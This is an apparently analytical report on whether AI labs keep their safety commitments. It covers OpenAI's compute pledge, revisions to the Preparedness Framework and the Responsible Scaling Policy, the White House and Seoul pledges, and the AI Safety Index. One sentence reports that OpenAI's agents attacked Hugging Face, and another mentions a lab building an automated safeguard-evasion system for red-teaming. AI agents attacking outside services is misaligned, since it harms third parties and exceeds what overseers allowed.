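On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the team.

Both resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research. Days later, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that its computing power had never come close to the promised 20% and that management had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarized a *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

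OpenAI never announced that it was ending the pledge. When US senators asked about it in 2024, OpenAI replied that it had promised the computing power to safety work across the company rather than to one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was mainly about the Superalignment team, so applicants could reasonably have expected that team to get most of the chips.

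The pledge was also too vague to check. According to Quartz, one person told reporters that OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its total every year. Giving safety research 20 units a year would take 20% of the total in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth. Giving it 20 units spread evenly over the four years would take 5% in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

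The *New Yorker*'s figure is lower than even the lenient reading requires for the first year. OpenAI could still argue that other teams made up the difference or that it has until July 2027. It has published no figures on how it counts, so nobody outside the company can refute either argument.

Time inconsistency fits the case well. The pledge was most useful in July 2023, when OpenAI was hiring for the team. Over the following months, ChatGPT's customers and new models needed the same chips, so each chip given to alignment research cost more in lost business. OpenAI may have been sincere when it announced the pledge, but it did little to protect it from its own later priorities.

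### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework as a test version in December 2023. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, including persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced it on April 15, 2025.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if risk is medium or lower after safeguards | Allowed for a model with High capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
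| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | No longer tracked |
| Careless rivals | No exception | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on conditions |

The change to the release rule was smaller than news reports made it sound. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, after previously refusing to release any rated above medium. But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a dangerous model if its safeguards worked well enough. The new grades describe what a model can do before safeguards, so the old and new labels can't be compared directly.

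The clause on competitors does loosen OpenAI's commitments. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than the headlines suggested, but for most of them, OpenAI decides whether it has complied. If every lab had such a clause, one careless developer would lower the standard for all of them, because each could reduce its safeguards to slightly above that developer's.

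OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models improved. It planned to handle persuasion by restricting political uses in its terms of service and watching for violations. Axios noted in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that recent models had already reached medium in the persuasion category, so the next level would have triggered the release limit.

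Critics disagreed about how bad the new version was. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that it barely specified how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz argued that the framework covered too few dangers, because OpenAI would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. He also objected to leaving society at large to deal with persuasion, since OpenAI's own top grade for that risk had described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests.

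In May 2026 OpenAI supplemented its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, with the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how it complies with California's law and the European code of practice. The new document includes a section on harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the European code requires developers to assess. OpenAI had stopped its voluntary tracking of a similar risk a year earlier, and it most likely added this section because of the European code.

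### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2023) built its policy on AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models required stricter safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that it would "pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever it couldn't keep up with the required safeguards. In a footnote, it warned against a race to the bottom, writing that other companies' dangerous models did "not mean it is acceptable for ours" to be dangerous. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government that year, Anthropic described its protocols as ones it was "unilaterally adopting".

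Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. The table shows five of the revisions, with reasons from Anthropic's announcements and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Short intervals led to rushed tests | It had just finished a round three days late |
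| March 31, 2025 | No more promise to define tests for each safety level before building models at the level below | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels | It adopted ASL-3 safeguards seven weeks later |
| May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats lay elsewhere | It adopted ASL-3 safeguards eight days later |
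| February 24, 2026 | The promise to pause depends on competitors | One lab pausing alone could make the world less safe | Two weeks earlier it had found a key threshold harder to rule out |
| July 8, 2026 | AI-driven research counts as a threshold only if progress speeds up | The threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement | METR estimated in November that progress on some tasks had doubled |

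Anthropic thus made its safety levels easier to reach in spring 2025, shortly before it had to reach one. It partly offset the March change by defining two further thresholds in the same revision. But it left the safeguards for ASL-4 for a later update, and in the February 2026 rewrite it gave up listing specific safeguards for future levels.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) rewrote the policy to separate what the company would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The company conceded that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

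Anthropic had already discussed careless competitors in the 2023 footnote and had allowed for an emergency in which a reckless actor forced it to act. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, and over the years the exception for careless competitors expanded into the main rule.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy still contains two promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. One applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. The other applies when it has strong evidence that all competitors who will soon have one are taking adequate precautions. Neither covers a close race between several labs in which at least one is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause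 in other cases, as it did that November, but it didn't promise to do so.

In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, seeks outside reviews, and keeps a public list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives old goals with their original wording. One was to build a system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program. The company reported meeting this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

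Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could rise gradually without fixed thresholds and no single moment would set off an alarm. Labs can also change fixed thresholds, as happened with the one for automated research.

- In May 2025 an AI crossed the lower of two such thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.
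- In February 2026 it had to be able to compress two years of past AI progress into one.
- Since July 2026 it has had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or else progress must double, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely.

Suppose human researchers began to find improvements half as often and AI made up the difference. Total progress would be unchanged, so Anthropic would not consider the second condition met, even though AI was producing half the improvements. Because METR's estimate is close to two, small differences in definition can decide whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. The policy may still have had some effect. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) ("Anthropic has activated part of its safety framework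 ahead of its listing") reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that the company activated that part in November.

### Telling learning from retreat

Labs have good reasons to revise rules they wrote before they had the relevant facts. Anthropic, which described its first policy as "building the airplane while flying it", found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. Keeping such a rule forever would not make a company safer. Labs would also make fewer or vaguer promises if they could never revise them.

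Time inconsistency means that even a sincere company can always find a reason to revise a promise when it becomes hard to keep. An observer can ask four questions to judge whether the company learned something or backed down.

| Question | 20% pledge | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there notice? | No | On the day, with an incomplete list of changes | On the day, with reasons |
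| Was a limit about to apply? | Yes, demand for chips was growing | Probably, since OpenAI expected models to reach High in biology soon | Probably, since a threshold was getting hard to rule out |
| Did anything replace what the lab removed? | Nothing outsiders could check | Partly, with usage rules for persuasion and conditions on the clause about rivals | Partly, with risk reports, outside reviews and public goals |
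| Who had to approve? | Nobody outside management, as far as is known | OpenAI's leadership, under a board committee's oversight | Anthropic's board, after consulting its trust |

Timing is the easiest of these clues to overrate, because a company often discovers that a rule is badly written only when it is about to apply it. If 70% of retreats and 40% of honest corrections come shortly before a limit applies, that timing favors a retreat by a likelihood ratio of only 1.75. Several such changes in a row are stronger evidence of a retreat, especially if they all loosen the rules. Anthropic's record since February is mixed. In April it gave its trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it promised to disclose when it redacts a risk report, but it also changed its guarantee of access to the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least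 200 employees.

By these tests, OpenAI's change to the 20% pledge looks like a retreat, since the company neither explained it nor replaced the pledge with anything checkable. The 2025 Preparedness Framework combined a sensible reorganization with two loosened rules, and only the reorganization clearly reflects learning. Anthropic was the most open about its change, but it also gave up the most, because it had previously promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It had real information that other labs and governments weren't following its example as it had hoped, but a unilateral promise would have mattered in that same situation.

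SB 53 now requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But Anthropic and OpenAI both address the law in compliance documents separate from their voluntary frameworks, so an observer has to check whether a promise appears in the compliance document, which the state can enforce, or only in the voluntary one.

A waiting period would do more to solve the problem Kydland and Prescott described. A two-year wait would outlast several generations of models, but a lab could promise that any weakening of its policy will take effect only after six months, unless an independent body agrees there is an emergency. Under this rule, Anthropic's original promise to pause would have stayed in force until late August 2026. Staff, officials and rivals would have had six months to object, and Anthropic would have had to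 decide under the old rules whether to release Fable 5 in June.

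## How often commitments have been kept

The promises that Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote are well known partly because the companies rewrote them, so they are a poor sample for judging how often AI companies keep their word. Pledges that many companies made in the same words at about the same time are a better sample. Two good examples are the White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul summit pledges of 2024.

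### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores all 16 companies on the evidence they had published by the end of 2024.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator. They gave a point only if the company itself had published enough evidence, so leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

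The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI 37%, and Apple 13%. The paper gives different scores in its text and tables for two companies, Palantir (37% or 47%) and Scale AI (37% or 40%).

| Commitment | Average score | What the researchers found |
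|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | 14 companies got full marks, many because they make neither |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do, but only 5 reported safety tests |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had arrangements to share with the government |
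| Attack their own models to find weaknesses | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% or 23% | At least 10 companies scored zero |

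The two averages for model weights come from the same disagreement about Palantir, which scores 0% in the text and 100% in a table.

The study's main limitation is that it can't distinguish undisclosed compliance from noncompliance. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence. A company could score zero for protecting model weights because it left them exposed, or because it guarded them well but withheld the details to avoid helping thieves. The averages are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often companies kept their commitments.

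Some scores are also too high. Anthropic got all four points for labeling audio and images because it makes no models that produce them. With that commitment excluded, it would have scored 77%. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also cannot show that the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies may have kept their promises without changing their practices.

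### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it had a deadline. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit in France, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That summit opened on February 10, 2025. Four more companies joined the pledge after Seoul.

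METR (2025) reported that twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. This 60% compliance rate is lenient because it counts xAI, which had published only a draft. The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test and found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had fallen short on some part of the pledge.

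The summit deadline seems to have influenced when companies published their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks and noted that over half of the frameworks dated from 2025. If those frameworks belong to the same 12 companies, at least seven came out between January and March, around the time of the summit.

Once the deadline had passed, the remaining companies had little reason to hurry. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty companies still lacked a framework in November 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of these as having published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for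 AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

The signatories also made promises that were harder to keep than publishing a framework. They said they would set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't stay below them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low scores. It found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

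The pledge let companies change their approach if they explained why in public, so a lab that rewrites its framework and gives reasons has kept that part of it. The promise not to deploy is harder to reconcile with a framework that lets a lab go ahead because its rivals are careless. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

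### Late and missing system cards

Labs usually publish a system card, which Google and xAI call a model card, on the day they release a major model. The best-known exceptions date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Release | Card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
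| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so didn't need its own system card. The White House commitments partly support this argument, because the version OpenAI signed covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best. Google described the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, which is a weaker excuse because the public could already use it. In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge over that model.

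When a card is late, outsiders can't examine the test results until people are already using the model, though the lab may still have run its tests on time. The five cases can't give a failure rate, because they are the ones people noticed and complained about.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published its latest index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, mostly from public documents, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they chose, and the institute averaged their grades.

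The table shows the results beside the other two records. The "Current harms" area covers how models behave in safety tests, real incidents and military use.

| Company | Index score and grade | Current harms | White House score | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | 80% | Published |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | 83% | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | 77% (Google) | Published |
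| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D- | 67% | Published |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | C- | Did not sign | Promised, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | C- | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | Did not sign | Published |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D- | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | Did not sign | Promised, not published |

The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade in that category, a D+. The experts also found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

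The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume their official statements are truthful. For example, its AI Safety Index records that Anthropic has put most of its safety framework into practice, but the source is Anthropic's own survey response. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

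A company with a poor grade could also question the institute's neutrality. The index treats answering the institute's survey as a good sign, along with endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organized. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group where Nathan Calvin worked when OpenAI subpoenaed him. The institute chose experts it considered free of conflicts of interest. But it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether any of this affected the results.

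Chinese companies have a different complaint, which is that the index grades them on voluntary self-governance. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the institute conceded that this is less common in China, where companies already face binding rules on AI. The 2026 edition gave the experts a summary of those rules, but Chinese companies still got low grades for having no published framework.

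### Where the measures agree

The White House study and the index rank the four companies they share in almost the same order, with only Anthropic and OpenAI swapped. With just four companies, an order at least this similar would occur by chance one time in six. The Seoul record is also consistent with the White House scores. All six companies that scored above 60% published a framework. Of the four lower-scoring companies that signed both pledges, Cohere and Nvidia published one, but IBM and Inflection did not.

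This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three measures depend heavily on what companies publish. A company that has a large policy staff and regularly publishes reports will do well on all three, regardless of how safe its models are.

How well a company does depends heavily on what is measured. IBM had the highest score, 95 out of 100, in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates companies on how much they disclose about their models. But it scored only 53% on the White House commitments and had no framework for severe risks. Anthropic, which leads the AI Safety Index, didn't submit a report to the transparency index, so the researchers had to gather its information themselves.

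The grades for current harms depend less on what a company publishes. Meta ranks fourth overall but does worse in this area than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no safety framework. xAI has published one but gets a failing grade in this area, partly because its Grok model produced sexual images of real people, including minors.

OpenAI scored highest in the index on risk assessment. A few weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence, it became public that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A single incident can't discredit the grade, which rewarded OpenAI for testing its models broadly. The institute had noticed a relevant gap, because OpenAI had disclosed that some outside testing finished only after its staff were already using a model widely.

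### Which promises companies keep

The table arranges some of the promises by how many companies showed that they had kept them.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Join a forum on AI safety standards | 16 of 16 | Precise, cheap, easy to check |
| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 | Cheap, easy to check, good advertising |
| Publish a safety framework | 12 of 20 | Precise, fairly cheap, easy to check, with a deadline |
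| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Less precise, hard to check |
| Share private information with the government | 2 of 16 | Potentially costly, hard to check |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 | Vague, potentially costly, hard to check |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 | Vague |

Companies seem to keep promises that are precise, undemanding and easy to check, but these features usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. The best evidence on how much a promise's demands matter comes from the commitment to share information. Every company joined a forum, which required little more than membership, but only two had agreed to give the government access that the public didn't have. This comparison is imperfect because the two promises also differ in how easily outsiders can check them.

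Precise wording may matter less to whether a promise is kept than it seems to. A company may fail the researchers' own test of a vague promise because it understood the promise differently. The evidence on deadlines is a little stronger, because so many frameworks appeared around the summit in France. But it comes from a single deadline, and companies may also have been preparing for new laws.

The sample shows almost nothing about whether outside inspection makes companies more likely to keep their promises. Neither pledge provided for an inspector with access to the companies, so there are no inspected promises to compare with the rest. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of scores suggests, because the same few companies appear in both records.

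### A starting estimate for a new pledge

Anthropic has promised to propose, by December 15, 2026, ways for governments to support embedded evaluators. Like the Seoul pledge, this promise requires a company to publish a document by a certain date, so an observer could use the Seoul compliance rate of 60% as an initial estimate of the chance that Anthropic will keep it.

The observer can then adjust for Anthropic's record, such as the safety goal it reported meeting almost three months early. Suppose that 50% of companies that will meet their next deadline have a recent success like this, compared with 20% of those that will miss it. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, which raises the odds that Anthropic will meet its next deadline to 3.75 to 1, a probability of about 79%.

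The starting rate is quite uncertain because it comes from only twenty companies. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%, and the final estimate would range from about 62% to 90%. These figures estimate only the chance that Anthropic will publish a proposal on time, not whether the proposal will be any good.

The choice of comparison matters even more. If Anthropic had promised to give the government private information, the closest precedent would be that 2 of 16 companies showed they had arranged to do so. Starting from 12.5%, the same good record would raise the estimate to only 26%. That starting rate is probably too low, because some companies may have shared information without announcing it. Neither rate is a suitable starting point for a promise to stop training a dangerous model, because giving up a product is a much bigger sacrifice than publishing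 a report.

### Evidence from climate pledges

Companies have been making climate promises for longer, and researchers can compare many of them with measured emissions. In a 2025 paper, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting emissions ended in 2020. They found that 9% missed their targets and 31% stopped reporting on them, which leaves about 60% that met them. This rate is probably similar to the Seoul rate by coincidence, but it is much more precise because the sample is larger.

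The companies that missed their targets got very little press coverage for it and suffered no clear loss in the stock market. Yet announcing the targets had improved their press coverage and environmental ratings. A company that wasn't committed to meeting a target could therefore have gained from announcing one and lost almost nothing by missing it.

In a 2024 paper, Julia Bingler and colleagues tested climate pledges for cheap talk more directly, using a language model to measure how vague the commitments were in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. Commitments tended to be vaguer at companies that supported a voluntary disclosure standard and more specific at companies that investors had singled out for pressure on climate. Companies with vaguer commitments also tended to have faster growth in emissions. These are correlations, so they don't prove that investor pressure made companies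 more specific.

Two of these findings probably apply to AI companies. First, promises often lapse without an announcement, as OpenAI's pledge of computing power did, so an observer should note when a promise is due and check it then. Second, signing a general pledge is weaker evidence that a company will follow through than answering specific demands from people who can penalize the company.

The 60% rate is harder to apply to AI. Emissions have a standard unit, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk from an AI model. The pandemic also cut many companies' emissions in 2020, so some may have met their targets by luck. And few of those targets required a company to hold back its most valuable product, which a promise to pause AI development might require.
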